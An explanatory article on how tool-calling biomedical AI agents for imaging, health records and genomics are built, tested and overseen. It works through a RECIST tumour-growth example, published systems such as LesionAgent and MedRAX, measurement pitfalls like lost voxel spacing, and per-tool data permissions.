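# Biomedical AI agents that call imaging and data tools: how they are built, tested and overseen

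## What a tool-calling biomedical agent is

A tool-calling biomedical agent is a software system in which a language model works on a medical or biological question by running other programs, called tools, and reading what they return. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text a user supplies, which is enough for it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. On its own it produces only text. The tools do what a language model does badly or cannot do, such as outlining a tumour on a scan, fetching a blood result from a hospital record or searching a genomic database.

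Research on these systems is recent, and little of it has taken place in clinics. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from January 2022 to July 2026 and provisionally included 557 studies of medical systems that carry out multistep tasks by planning, calling tools or similar means. Most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulated settings, old patient data and small expert reviews.

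A *modality* is a kind of medical data, such as CT, MRI, X-ray, pathology slides, genomic data or clinical text. A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text. A *tool* is any program that the language model can call, from a one-line formula to a large neural network for segmentation, which means marking the pixels (or voxels, in a 3D scan) that belong to an organ or lesion. The *arguments* of a call are the inputs to the tool, such as the image series, the organ and the units. The *planner* is the language model that picks the tool, fills in the arguments and decides when to stop. Papers also call it the controller, orchestrator or agent core. The *agent* consists of the planner, its tools and the loop that connects them.

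### The call loop

The planner reads the question and writes a call, which contains the name of a tool and its arguments. The harness, the software around the planner, runs the tool and adds the output to the text that the planner reads next. The planner then either writes another call or answers.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind in *DeepTumorVQA*, a benchmark of questions about abdominal CT scans. It has four tools, which segment an organ, measure an organ, crop the image, and look up clinical criteria in a knowledge base of 27 entries. The agent runs for at most eight steps. To answer a question about fatty liver, it is expected to look up the criterion, measure the density of the liver and then the spleen, and compare the two.

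A *trajectory* is the full sequence of calls, arguments, outputs and intermediate decisions on one case. *MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark for clinical tool agents, writes each step as a triple of tool, arguments and result, sᵢ = (τᵢ, αᵢ, ρᵢ).

An agent can change course after reading an output, unlike a script that always segments, measures and compares in the same order, even though the script would also produce a list of triples. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of these systems, accordingly marks planning as absent where the workflow is fixed or has only simple branches.

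### An invented case: has the liver tumour grown?

In an invented case, a doctor asks an agent whether a patient's liver tumour grew between CT scans in March and June. The patient is on treatment, and the scans show one tumour.

| Step | Call and arguments | Output | Where an error could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Segment: March scan, liver tumour | Outline of one tumour | The outline leaves out part of the tumour or takes in a vessel |
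| 2 | Segment: June scan, liver tumour | Outline of one tumour | The planner passes the wrong image series; the tool outlines a neighbouring cyst or misses a new tumour |
| 3 | Calculate change: both outlines, longest diameter | 30 mm, then 33 mm: up 3 mm, or 10% | The planner asks for volume instead of diameter; the tool uses the wrong voxel size |
| 4 | Look up: RECIST 1.1, progression | A rise of at least 20% and 5 mm, or a new lesion | The search returns a criterion for another disease; the planner drops half of the rule |
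| 5 | None: the planner answers | "It has grown by 3 mm, which is below the threshold for progression" | The planner misreads an output or leaves out a caveat |

RECIST 1.1 is the standard set of rules for judging in clinical trials whether a solid tumour has responded to treatment. *RECIST 1.1 guidelines for solid tumors*, from the European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer (EORTC), calls for adding up the longest diameters of at most five target lesions, with no more than two in any organ. Lymph nodes have separate rules. The disease counts as having progressed if the sum rises by at least 20% and by at least 5 mm from its smallest value during the study, or if a new lesion appears.

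An agent can easily compare a change in tumour volume with a threshold meant for diameter, and the error is hard to notice. Segmentation tools produce a three-dimensional outline, so it is natural to compute volume from it. RECIST, however, uses the longest diameter in a single plane, as *Lite ENSAM* (2025), a paper on a small CT segmentation model, points out. If a roughly spherical tumour grows 10% in diameter, its volume grows 33% (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). An agent that compared this 33% with RECIST's 20% threshold would report progression when RECIST gives stable disease. The equivalent threshold for volume would be about 73%. *Lite ENSAM* also cites evidence that volume can be the more sensitive measure.

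The other error is in the doctor's question, which names only two scans. This can make the conclusion wrong even if every call in the table runs correctly. Suppose the record also holds a scan from May on which the tumour had shrunk to 27 mm. RECIST measures growth from the smallest sum, so the increase is 6 mm, or 22%, and the patient has progressive disease.

*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a general survey, scores tool calls separately on whether the agent chose the right tool, whether it supplied the correct arguments and whether the call ran successfully. These checks would catch the wrong image series and the request for volume, but would not by themselves catch a segmentation tool that received the right scan, ran without an error message and mistakenly outlined a cyst.

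### A real system for the same task

*LesionAgent* (Rokuss, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a cancer patient's CT scans over many months and assigns the RECIST response. The planner, Claude Opus 5.5 in the main tests, has 18 tools and cannot run code of its own. On the baseline scan, one model proposes lesions, and the planner accepts or rejects each one after viewing images. At the next scan, a registration tool aligns the two scans and maps each lesion's position onto the new one, where another model segments the lesion. The harness keeps a table of every lesion at every visit. Ordinary code, not the language model, computes the diameters and applies the RECIST rules. On the clinical dataset that the team used to develop the system, the median read took 101 tool calls.

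The imaging models failed in much the same way as in the invented case. Some outlines were far too small, the tracking model sometimes followed a neighbouring structure, and registration sometimes pointed to a spot beside the lesion. LesionAgent therefore uses a second model to segment each lesion, and warns the planner if the long axes of the two outlines differ by more than 5 mm or 30%, whichever is larger. In one case this check caught an outline that included a vessel, and switching to the other outline cut the error in the long axis from 9.3 mm to 1.4 mm.

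Rokuss and colleagues tested how much the loop itself contributed by running the same imaging models in a fixed order with fixed rules. Over 56 follow-up scans from two public datasets, the fixed version falsely reported progression 33 times and LesionAgent did so twice. Most of the difference comes from LesionAgent checking the same place on the baseline scan when a lesion appears at follow-up, to see whether it was already there. This caution can also make the agent miss real progressions. On one of the two datasets, it missed five of 11, two of them because it was waiting for a later scan to confirm a new lesion.

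The team also cites evidence that, for the change in a single lesion, the 95% limits of agreement between human readers are near ±30%. The 10% growth in the invented case is well inside that range, so a careful answer to the doctor would say so.

### One generalist model, or an agent with tools

Before tool-calling agents became common, many researchers expected a single model to replace narrow ones. Harvard Medical School's *Can Jack-Of-All-Trades AI Reshape Medicine?* argues that most medical AI models do one or two tasks, such as reading mammograms, while doctors combine scans, blood tests, notes and genetic results. A generalist model would take in all of these and handle many tasks.

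Google's Med-PaLM M was the best-known attempt. Tu, Azizi and colleagues trained it on 14 tasks from 12 datasets (*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI*, 2023). The tasks included answering medical exam questions, writing chest X-ray reports, classifying skin lesions and mammograms, and detecting genetic variants. The model used the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, for all of them. Its performance was competitive with or better than the best earlier results on every task, and it often beat specialist models by a wide margin. Clinicians ranked reports on 246 chest X-rays side by side, and in 40.5% of comparisons they preferred the report from the 84-billion-parameter version to the radiologist's.

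BiomedGPT is a smaller, open model based on the same idea. In *BiomedGPT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) put its size at 1/3,088 of the largest Med-PaLM M, or about 180 million parameters, and report the best results to date in 16 of 25 experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2024. Alan Flurry of the University of Georgia describes a model that reads MRI, CT, pathology and microscopy images along with clinical notes and research papers. For most of these results, the team fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on each dataset separately, so a hospital would run a family of related models rather than a single general one.

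The main argument for using a single model is that no information gets lost between components. In the invented case, the segmentation tool passes on an outline and the calculator turns it into "33 mm", but the planner receives no information about the tumour's blurred edge. A single model keeps both the image and the question available until it answers. Fan and colleagues warn that in agents, an error in one module can spread to the next, and a fluent final explanation can hide earlier uncertainty. Training one model on several tasks may also help. The 84-billion-parameter Med-PaLM M wrote slightly better X-ray reports when its training included X-ray classification, but the gain was under one percentage point on most measures.

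A hospital can test each separate tool on its own scanners and patients, and replace it when a better one appears. Rokuss and colleagues make this point about LesionAgent, which can take a new detector without retraining, but they add that the agent is only as good as the models it runs. A generalist model is harder to fix because its tasks share weights. Retraining it to improve mammography also changes the weights it uses to read skin lesions, so the developer has to test everything again. Making the model bigger may not help either. Tu and colleagues found that a larger language component did little for mammography and dermatology, and suspected that the limiting factor was the image encoder, which turns pixels into input for the language model. They named tool use with specialist models as another route. Testing each tool is not enough to validate an agent, however, because an accurate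 segmentation and a correct calculator can still combine to produce the volume error described above.

*DeepTumorVQA* allows a rough comparison of models with and without tools on 10,000 multiple-choice questions about abdominal CT. Without extra training or tools, the vision-language models that Chen and colleagues tested on 2D slices did little better than chance at measurement, with 24 to 32% correct on questions with four options. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model since succeeded by Qwen3.8, rose from 29% to 65% on these questions when it could call tools that returned values measured by experts. Training can narrow the gap between models with and without tools. Meissa-4B, a small medical model, reached 66.3% over all question types without tools after training on 428,000 questions and answers. A version trained on 20,000 example trajectories reached 63.8% with perfect tools. The version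 with tools was better at measurement (78% against 67%) but worse at questions that compare or count several findings. The two versions had different amounts and kinds of training, so the result does not settle which design is better, but it suggests that tools help most with measurement.

In practice the designs overlap, because the planner of a modern imaging agent is often a generalist vision-language model. Fan and colleagues classify BiomedGPT as a model that can serve as either planner or tool. In MMedAgent, an early example from 2024, a multimodal model chooses among specialist medical tools.

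### Clinical agents and research agents

A clinical agent works on one patient's data and answers a question about that patient's care. Examples include LesionAgent and agents that query a patient's record or support decisions in oncology. The term "clinical" describes the agent's task and does not imply approval. Rokuss and colleagues, for example, call LesionAgent a research system that has not been validated for clinical use.

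A research agent analyses datasets and produces a finding, a statistical model or a hypothesis. Fan and colleagues describe systems that call genomic databases over the web. They also describe a language model with a code interpreter that used clinical datasets to build prediction models about as good as published ones. Biomni, a general-purpose agent for biomedical research, belongs to this group.

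The same tool can serve both kinds of agent, but its errors affect them differently. Suppose a segmentation tool trims the edge of every tumour on scans from one make of scanner. If a single patient has two scans from that scanner, the trimming largely cancels out when they are compared. In a study of 5,000 patients from several hospitals, it could create a false difference in tumour size between hospitals, and no single scan would look wrong enough for anyone to notice. A clinician can check the outline on one patient's images, but a researcher has to check samples, code and statistical assumptions.

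### Why a correct answer is not enough

In the invented case, the agent could outline a 32 mm cyst in June instead of the tumour and still correctly report that growth was below the threshold. The doctor would have no reason to doubt the report. At the next scan, the agent might measure the same cyst again and miss the tumour's growth.

Rokuss and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Claude Opus 5.5 all of a patient's scans in one prompt, without tools, and asked it for the lesions and the response. On the clinical dataset of 14 patients, it found just 13% of the lesions. Yet its balanced accuracy on the response (its agreement with the radiologists, averaged over the response categories) was only about seven points below LesionAgent's 95%. Only four of the 23 follow-ups showed a change in response, so a few lucky guesses could change that score a lot. A clinician who received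 "stable disease" from such a run would have no outline to check against the scan for most of the lesions.

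## Connecting the agent to images, records and databases

Before the planner can call a tool, a developer has to give the tool a description the model can read, arguments of fixed types, a wrapper that converts files into its input format, and an output the model can interpret. Mistakes in any of these are easy to miss because the tool usually still runs.

### Turning a program into a callable tool

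The tool description is a few sentences of plain text covering what the tool does and which inputs it takes. The planner reads it along with the user's question. Su and Wang (2026), in *LAMMI-Pathology*, describe a pathology agent with an image-matching tool whose description instructs the planner to pass only a valid file path, never a description of the image. Stating what the tool cannot do also helps. TotalSegmentator, a common CT program, outlines 104 anatomical structures, but Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026) note in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* that its labels omit the tumour volumes needed for radiotherapy. A planner given only the description "segments CT scans" could easily call it to outline a tumour.

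A typed argument accepts only certain values, such as a file reference, a number in a stated unit or an item from a fixed list. *MHub.ai* (2026), which describes a platform for imaging models, gives every body region one identifier, such as HEART, and writes a tumour in the left lung as LEFT_LUNG+TUMOR. The harness can then reject "left lung mass" before the tool runs, but it cannot catch a valid identifier for the wrong organ or a valid scan from the wrong month.

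The wrapper converts the file formats. In a pipeline from Rijhwani's *Bridging Radiology and Pathology* (2026), the wrapper downloads a scan from the hospital's image archive, converts its format, runs TotalSegmentator, converts the resulting mask back and uploads it to the archive.

For the June scan in the invented liver case, a call might look like this:

```
{
  "tool": "segment_ct",
  "arguments": {
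    "series_id": "june_ct_series_4",
    "target": "LIVER+TUMOR",
    "volume_unit": "mL"
  }
}
```

The wrapper could return:

```
{
  "status": "completed",
  "mask_id": "mask_0187",
  "source_series": "june_ct_series_4",
  "voxel_count": 100000,
  "voxel_spacing_mm": [0.7, 0.7, 1.0],
  "volume_mL": 49.0
}
```

The mask consists of millions of zeros and ones, so it stays in a file. The planner receives an identifier, which it can pass to a measuring tool, and a few numbers with their units. The voxel count and spacing let other software recompute the volume.

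### What makes each data type difficult

Hospitals store scans in DICOM, a standard format that combines pixels with details of the patient, the hospital and the equipment, as *DICOMHawk* (2026) explains. A CT series is usually stored as one file per slice, and software has to stack the slices in the right order. One examination can contain several series of the same organ, for example with and without contrast dye. Many research tools instead take NIfTI, which holds the whole volume in one file, so agents such as the one in *NeuroAgent* (2026) include a conversion module. Results can go back into DICOM as a segmentation object. According to *Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial* (2026), this object can record what the outlined region is, how it was outlined and which image it belongs to.

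A digitised pathology slide can exceed a billion pixels. *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) describes an agent that starts from a thumbnail and then requests crops by position and size, each about 1,000 pixels on its long side. Accuracy was highest with 20 steps, among settings from one to 25. *JevNavAgent* (2026) reports that cell detail is illegible in the thumbnail, and that models often answer that a small finding is present when the image is too coarse to show it.

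A variant file lists where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. The positions depend on which version of the reference the laboratory used, so a tool that assumes the wrong version looks up the wrong positions. *DISCERN* (2026) includes a test in which the stated version contradicts the file's contents, and the agent should report the discrepancy and leave the variants unchanged. *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) found that an earlier set of test questions gave no reference version, which made exact positions impossible to check. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) lists choosing the wrong database interface as another type of agent error.

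**Health records.** Many hospital systems exchange records in FHIR, a standard that splits a record into linked items called resources, such as an observation, a procedure or a prescription. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,931 questions about real, de-identified records. The average patient had about 9,000 resources, or some 3 million tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads), far too many for the prompt used in the study. The agent therefore has to search the record, and it may get no error message when it searches in the wrong place. When asked how often staff had recorded a patient's ostomy output, one agent looked under procedures, found nothing and answered zero, although there were 68 entries under observations. Another searched for respiratory rate by its international code, while the hospital used a local one. Empty results are hard to interpret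 because the correct answer to about 24% of the questions was empty.

**Free text.** Clinical notes contain abbreviations, copied passages and uncertain statements. They often leave out values that a tool needs, which matters a great deal for clinical calculators.

### Published risk scores as tools

Doctors use risk scores to estimate, for example, how likely a patient with pneumonia is to die. Most of these scores exist only in journal articles. *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn them into programs. A search of PubMed, the main index of medical literature, found 339,952 articles. GPT-3.5 picked out 33,033 that seemed to describe a new score, and GPT-4 drafted 24,190 programs from the titles and abstracts. GPT-4 then checked each draft against six criteria, such as whether the article and the program defined every input the same way. The 2,164 drafts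 that passed all six became a collection named RiskCalcs.

The team tested 100 of the calculators, the 50 most cited and 50 picked at random. Three annotators found the formulas correct in 87.6% of cases and the interpretation of the results correct in 89.0%. For each calculator, GPT-4 also made up five sets of patient values, and an annotator worked out the right results by hand. The agent's results matched in 458 of 500 tests, or 91.6%. It also passed 84 of 100 harder tests, which were written by people and included values close to a cut-off. These figures may be somewhat high because, where no online version of a score existed, the annotator worked from the same abstract as GPT-4, so a calculator could pass even if the abstract left out part of the score.

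Real notes were much harder for AgentMD. Jin and colleagues had it apply 16 common calculators to 698 emergency department notes, and physicians reviewed the five highest-risk patients for each calculator. Among patients who were at least partly eligible for the score, the physicians rated 52.3% of the calculations correct and another 28.5% partly correct. Two calculators did worst because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about values missing from the notes. A safer wrapper would not run without every input, or would return the lowest and highest possible scores. AgentMD has an instruction to estimate such a range but evidently did not always follow it. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and would probably read the notes better, but they cannot recover values that the notes omit.

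### Working on a 3D scan through text

*Agentic Large Language Models for Training-Free Neuro-Radiological Image Analysis* (Erdur, Scholz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for brain MRI with 24 tools, all of which run on local computers. The planner receives only text and pointers to files, not the scan itself.

Suppose a doctor asks for the volume of a brain tumour. The planner first calls a tool that compares the scans' headers with a standard brain atlas to check whether the scans line up with it. If they do not, other tools remove the skull from the images and align the scans. The planner then chooses a segmentation model for the type of tumour, such as glioma or metastasis. Further tools separate the lesions, measure each one and name the brain region it lies in. The planner writes its answer from these results.

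Erdur and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. On 150 single-visit cases from 50 patients, each model's best setup got between 95.6% and 98.4% of the requested values right. On 75 cases that compared visits, the range was 90.7% to 92.5%. Of the 64 runs in which the best GPT-5.4 setup made exactly the expected tool calls, 17 still contained at least one wrong value.

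Some of the failures occurred because the planner lacked information. In one setup, agents ran skull removal on images whose skulls had already been removed, which altered the images and made the segmentation worse. A wrapper could prevent this by recording which processing steps have been applied to a file. Every setup also misclassified a patient whose tumour volume was zero at two consecutive visits, reporting a complete response to treatment when the expert rating was stable disease. The volume was presumably right, but the planner also needed the information that there had been no measurable tumour at the earlier visit.

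The agent looks up the rules for judging treatment response in a document that a radiologist condensed from the published criteria. This document leaves out steroid doses and the patient's clinical condition, so the agent applies only the criteria that depend on images.

### A volume that doubles without an error message

The example output above lists 100,000 voxels, each measuring 0.7 by 0.7 by 1.0 mm. One voxel has a volume of 0.49 mm³, so the tumour measures 49,000 mm³, or 49 mL. If the wrapper loses the spacing and the next program assumes 1 mm in every direction, the same mask gives 100 mL, and a 30 mm diameter measured within a slice becomes 43 mm. The percentage change is still correct if the error affects both the March and June scans and they have the same spacing, but if it affects only June, a stable tumour appears to have doubled in volume.

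A scan can lose its spatial information when a program passes on the pixel values as a plain array of numbers. In *MedGeomBench-Core*, Wang (2026) ran 64 conversions of synthetic scans with common imaging software. All 64 kept the pixel values, but only 22 kept the positions. The 32 conversions that went through a plain array all lost spatial information, and none produced a warning. A geometry check already built into the software caught every conversion that changed the positions. Wang chose the test scans to strain the software, so the counts are not an estimate of how often the problem would occur in hospitals.

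Several checks can catch the error:

- Compare the mask's dimensions, spacing, orientation and origin with those of the source scan.
- Recompute the volume from the voxel count and the spacing in the original DICOM files.
- Run an object of known volume through the whole chain after every change to the wrapper.
- Measure an organ whose normal size is known. A liver of 1,500 mL would come out at about 3,060 mL.

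Looking at the outline on the scan may not reveal that the voxel spacing is wrong. *Comp2Comp* (2026), which covers CT software with FDA-cleared algorithms, describes a tool that takes the spacing from the DICOM header and can output pictures of the segmented aorta for manual checking. These pictures reveal an outline in the wrong place, but if only the spacing is wrong, the outline still covers the right voxels and can look correct.

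Occasionally the header itself is wrong, and the first two checks still pass. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, found altered headers in their copies of a brain MRI dataset, so they took the voxel size from the dataset's specification instead. They also found a mismatch in the order of the axes, which cut one model's score for locating tumours from 0.873 to 0.583, where 0.5 is chance, but barely changed its score for identifying slices that contained a tumour.

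### Four kinds of interface

The planner can reach its tools in several ways, and many agents combine them.

| Interface | What the planner writes | Flexibility | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function calls | A tool name and typed arguments | Low: only the operations that a developer has wrapped | High: software can check each argument before the call |
| Written code | A program, which the harness runs | High: almost any calculation | Low: someone has to read the code, which can run and still be wrong |
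| Viewer control | Commands to open, scroll or zoom | Medium: any view that the viewer offers | Medium: a reviewer can replay the views but cannot see what the model made of them |
| Database queries | A search with filters | Medium: anything the database holds | Medium: a query is short and easy to repeat, but an empty result is ambiguous |

Erdur and colleagues use fixed calls, while Biomni writes code. *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) has agents operate standard viewers for scans and slides.

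Lee and colleagues compared three of these options on their record questions, using OpenAI's o4-mini. With a single retrieval step, the model answered 25% of the questions correctly using free-form queries and 22% using fixed retrieval tools. Adding code to the fixed tools raised the score to 33%. When the agent could also search repeatedly, it reached 50%, compared with 20% for repeated searches without code. Three other models scored 44% to 47% in the best setup. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team limited them to 32,000 tokens of text at a time, so current agents may do much better. Code will probably still help newer agents, because a program can filter and count thousands of entries that a model would otherwise have to read one by one.

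Agent-written code also produced some of the errors that were hardest to notice. One agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach medicine. It fetched the right records, but its program looked for the drug's name in one field, while the hospital stored the name in a separate, linked resource. The program ran normally and returned zero instead of one. A fixed tool for listing prescriptions could follow that link every time, and a developer would need to test it only once. Fixed tools are therefore usually better for routine measurements and lookups, and code is better kept for questions that developers did not foresee.

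### Organising a larger set of tools

Every tool adds a description for the planner to read. Su and Wang divide LAMMI-Pathology's nine tools between two subordinate agents, grouping tools that tended to follow one another in example runs. One agent has four tools for describing slide images and looking up cancer types, and the other has five for genes and proteins. The planner reads a short description of each agent and sends one of them a question, and only that agent reads the descriptions of its own tools. A small language model then converts the request into the fields the tool expects, under instructions not to add information.

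On questions that Su and Wang drew from research papers, LAMMI-Pathology with a small open planner scored 0.809 for agreement with the reference answers, against 0.739 for a standard agent with GPT-5, which has since been superseded. But the language model that graded the answers flagged unsupported claims more often in LAMMI-Pathology's answers (a rate of 0.338 against 0.164), and GPT-5 did better on a public pathology benchmark. Su and Wang both grouped the tools and trained the planner on example trajectories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of grouping. Erdur and colleagues measured the reduction in tokens more clearly. For single-visit cases, GPT-5.4 read about 21,500 tokens per run as one agent with every tool, and about 16,600 when specialised agents handed the work to one another.

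### What each tool may read, write and send

Five of LAMMI-Pathology's nine tools query outside databases. Most send only a gene name or a tumour type, but one sends a passage of text to an outside service that picks out the genes and diseases in it. Sending a sentence from a paper is harmless, but sending a clinical note would disclose a patient's details outside the hospital.

A hospital therefore needs limits for each tool separately. For the liver case they might be:

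| Tool | May read | May write | May send outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | The two named CT series | A new mask file | Nothing |
| Record query | This patient's scans and reports | Nothing | Nothing |
| Criteria lookup | A local copy of RECIST | Nothing | Nothing |
| Archive upload | The finished mask | A new segmentation object, after a clinician approves it | Nothing |
| Web search | Public pages | Nothing | General medical terms |

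The harness should enforce these limits, since a prompt instruction cannot block a tool call. If the segmentation tool has no network access, a planning error cannot make it upload a scan. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test of agents on health records, similarly runs each task in its own container, with a server that holds only the record for that task, and logs every call. Writing to a record requires particular care, because other staff may act on what it contains. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that saves masks as separate DICOM objects, which clinicians can correct. The system logs each correction against the version of the model that drew the mask.

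The planner may also run outside the hospital. Erdur and colleagues keep the images local and send only text to the companies' servers. This protects the scans, but the text includes the doctor's question and everything the tools return. A file name or header field can contain the patient's name, so wrappers should replace such identifiers with codes, as in the example call. Jin and colleagues sent de-identified notes to GPT-4 through a cloud service that complied with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers, though its tools may still contact outside services.

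Web search is the easiest way for patient details to leak, because the planner writes the query itself. A query like "RECIST progression new liver lesion" doesn't identify the patient, but one that includes their age, home town, rare diagnosis and date of surgery could, even without a name. The harness should block or rewrite such a query before it leaves the hospital. Retrieved documents can also contain instructions, which the agent should read as text but not follow.

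## Choosing how the agent plans its tool calls

In a fixed workflow, developers write the order of tool calls into code in advance. A prompted planner is a general language model that picks each call as it goes along, guided only by written instructions. A trained planner is a language model whose weights developers have adjusted to improve its use of a particular set of tools. A self-extending agent also adds its own routines to its set of tools. Giving an agent more freedom helps it handle cases that nobody planned for, but it also gives testers more possible behaviour to check.

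### Fixed workflows

*Agent One Technical Report* (Farez, 2026) describes a platform that combines a hospital's image archive and viewer with three AI modules, for mammograms, chest X-rays and brain MRI. In each module, deep learning models first detect, outline or measure findings, then a separate stage drafts the report. For chest X-rays and brain MRI, deterministic rules fill in templates, so the same findings always produce the same text.

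In the mammography module, a vision-language model describes the study, and deterministic rules control whether the module uses that description. The module drafts a report only for studies that it classifies as negative or benign. Every other study gets a fixed report that leaves the interpretation to the radiologist. A physician must review, edit and sign all reports.

This rule makes false alarms fairly harmless, because the radiologist reads the study without a draft. A missed cancer is more dangerous, because the radiologist receives a draft that describes the breast as normal or the finding as benign. The most important figure for this design is therefore the share of cancers that the classifier labels negative or benign, which a developer can measure on old mammograms with known outcomes. Farez tested the malignancy and breast density outputs on five groups of patients that differed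 in region, equipment, how common the disease was and how doctors had established the diagnosis.

The taxonomy *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* would mark planning as absent in Agent One. Fixed workflows can still be elaborate. *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CTPA-Agent, which reads CT scans of the lung arteries. A classifier checks for 32 abnormalities, a vision-language model answers preset questions about each region, and a separate agent summarizes the answers.

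The weakness of a fixed sequence is that it cannot recheck a finding unless a developer included that step. The fixed version of LesionAgent gave so many false reports of progression mainly because it did not go back to the baseline scan, as the planner did. A developer could add that step, but someone would first have to notice that it was missing.

### Prompted planners and the ReAct pattern

Many prompted planners follow ReAct (short for reasoning and acting), a pattern that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Before each tool call, the planner writes brief reasoning based on what it has read so far.

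Suppose a doctor asks whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung. The planner might call a classifier first, because it is the quickest check, and get a probability of 55%. That is too uncertain to answer the question, so the planner might call another tool to mark the part of the image that matches the phrase "collapsed lung", and answer only after checking where the mark lies. If the classifier had returned 99%, the planner could have stopped there. A planner that had to write out all its calls in advance could not have used the classifier's result to decide whether to call the second tool.

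MedRAX, which Fallahpour, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this pattern for chest X-rays. Its eight tools are a classifier, a segmentation model, a report generator, a tool that finds the region matching a phrase, two models that answer questions about the image, a DICOM processor and an image viewer. The planner gets no extra training. According to *EATS* (2026), which adds a memory of past tool use to MedRAX, the system prompt tells the planner to rely on its own visual reasoning, treat the tools as complementary evidence and assess their outputs critically.

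In *MEISSA*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran MedRAX with Gemini 3 Flash, which Gemini 4 has since succeeded. Tools raised accuracy from 43.6% to 65.0% on 1,000 questions from MIMIC-CXR-VQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. The same agent scored 72.7% on ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 X-ray questions, while Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller open model, scored 46.6% with the same tools.

The gap between the two models supports an objection from Roschewitz and colleagues that a prompted planner works only if the language model already knows enough medicine to draw up a complete plan and can handle complicated tools. This objection matters less for the strongest current models, such as the one in LesionAgent, which worked well without extra training, than for small models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

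#### A planner that checks its own report

*Radiologist Copilot* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes the liver section of CT reports and then reviews it. The planner, Qwen3-32B, picks the tools. TotalSegmentator outlines the liver and any lesions. Hulu-Med, a vision-language model that reads 3D scans, answers questions about the liver's surface, its tissue, the bile ducts and any outlined lesions. The agent then picks a template based on past reports, writes the findings and impression, and adds references to three key slices. A quality-control tool reviews the format, content and wording. If the report fails, the tool sends its comments back to the planner for a revision. The whole task is limited to ten steps.

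On 367 scans, the agent scored 0.438 on GREEN, a measure in which a language model matches the findings in a generated report with those in the radiologist's. Hulu-Med alone scored 0.216. Removing the quality-control step barely changed the agent's score, to 0.436, but removing the targeted questions lowered it to 0.227.

Yu and colleagues say quality control had a small effect because most reports already met the standard. But the check uses Qwen3-32B, which reads only text, so it can catch a contradiction or a spelling mistake (the two kinds of error in the team's demonstration) but not a lesion that the imaging tools missed.

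The GREEN scores also need some caution. Roschewitz and colleagues describe a report that missed both of a patient's abnormal findings but still scored 0.88 because it repeated many normal ones. A shorter report that caught one of the two abnormalities scored 0.22. Radiologist Copilot comments on each part of the liver, so some of its gain may come from correctly reporting normal findings.

#### Limiting what the planner can write

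A developer can also narrow the planner's choices without fixing the whole sequence. In *System 1 agents* (2026), the decision-making model never writes free text. It assigns a probability to every available tool and to "none of these". Ordinary code then turns the chosen tool's arguments into further questions, each with a fixed set of answers. Each argument value must come from the user's request, the tool's definition or a preset policy.

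Such a planner can still choose the wrong tool, but it cannot call one that doesn't exist or fill in a blood result that is missing from the request. Made-up results are a real risk with clinical calculators. The team ran six of these decision models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, each on a single GPU (a processor suited to running neural networks).

### Trained planners

In 2024, Li, Yan and colleagues trained MMedAgent by instruction tuning, or further training on example requests paired with the desired responses. MMedAgent's example responses included the tool to call. The examples covered six tools, seven tasks and five modalities.

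MMedAgent learned to match a request to a tool, which is only part of planning. Yu and colleagues point out that agents of this type usually hand a report to a single tool rather than coordinating several. Fan, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Medical Imaging Agents via Experience-driven Self-skill Discovery* that MMedAgent had a balanced accuracy of 52.4% on glaucoma diagnosis, where chance is 50%. They attribute such results to a design meant for simpler questions and separate tool calls.

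#### Meissa: learning when to leave the tools alone

Meissa is a planner with 4 billion parameters that learned from recorded trajectories. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-4B and a large set of questions with known answers, which they sorted by difficulty:

- If Qwen3-VL-4B already answered correctly, the question became an example of answering directly. There were 8,200 of these.
- If it failed but Gemini 3 Flash succeeded without tools, Gemini's reasoning became the example. This gave another 9,800.
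- Gemini 3 Flash tried the remaining questions with tools or simulated colleagues, up to eight times each. The team kept only runs that reached the right answer, which supplied 23,900 examples.

The examples with tools come in two versions. One keeps the reasoning Gemini generated during the run, including reversals. For the other, a model given the correct answer rewrote the reasoning but left the tool calls unchanged. Training took about 12 hours on eight GPUs.

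The team then compared Meissa's own decisions about when to use tools with fixed policies on ChestAgentBench:

| Policy | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Meissa always answers directly | 54.2% | 1.2 s |
| Meissa always uses tools | 45.9% | 10.6 s |
| Meissa decides | 62.8% | 4.1 s |
| Best policy for each question, picked with hindsight | 63.2% | 3.4 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash with tools | 72.7% | 87.2 s |

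Meissa answered 72% of the questions directly. Forcing it to use tools made it perform worse than giving it none, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overlong prompts and misleading tool outputs. Gemini was about ten points more accurate than Meissa but took about 21 times as long, partly because it and its tools ran remotely. Gemini's 87 seconds per question could be too slow for a radiologist waiting at a screen but fast enough for an agent that prepares reports overnight.

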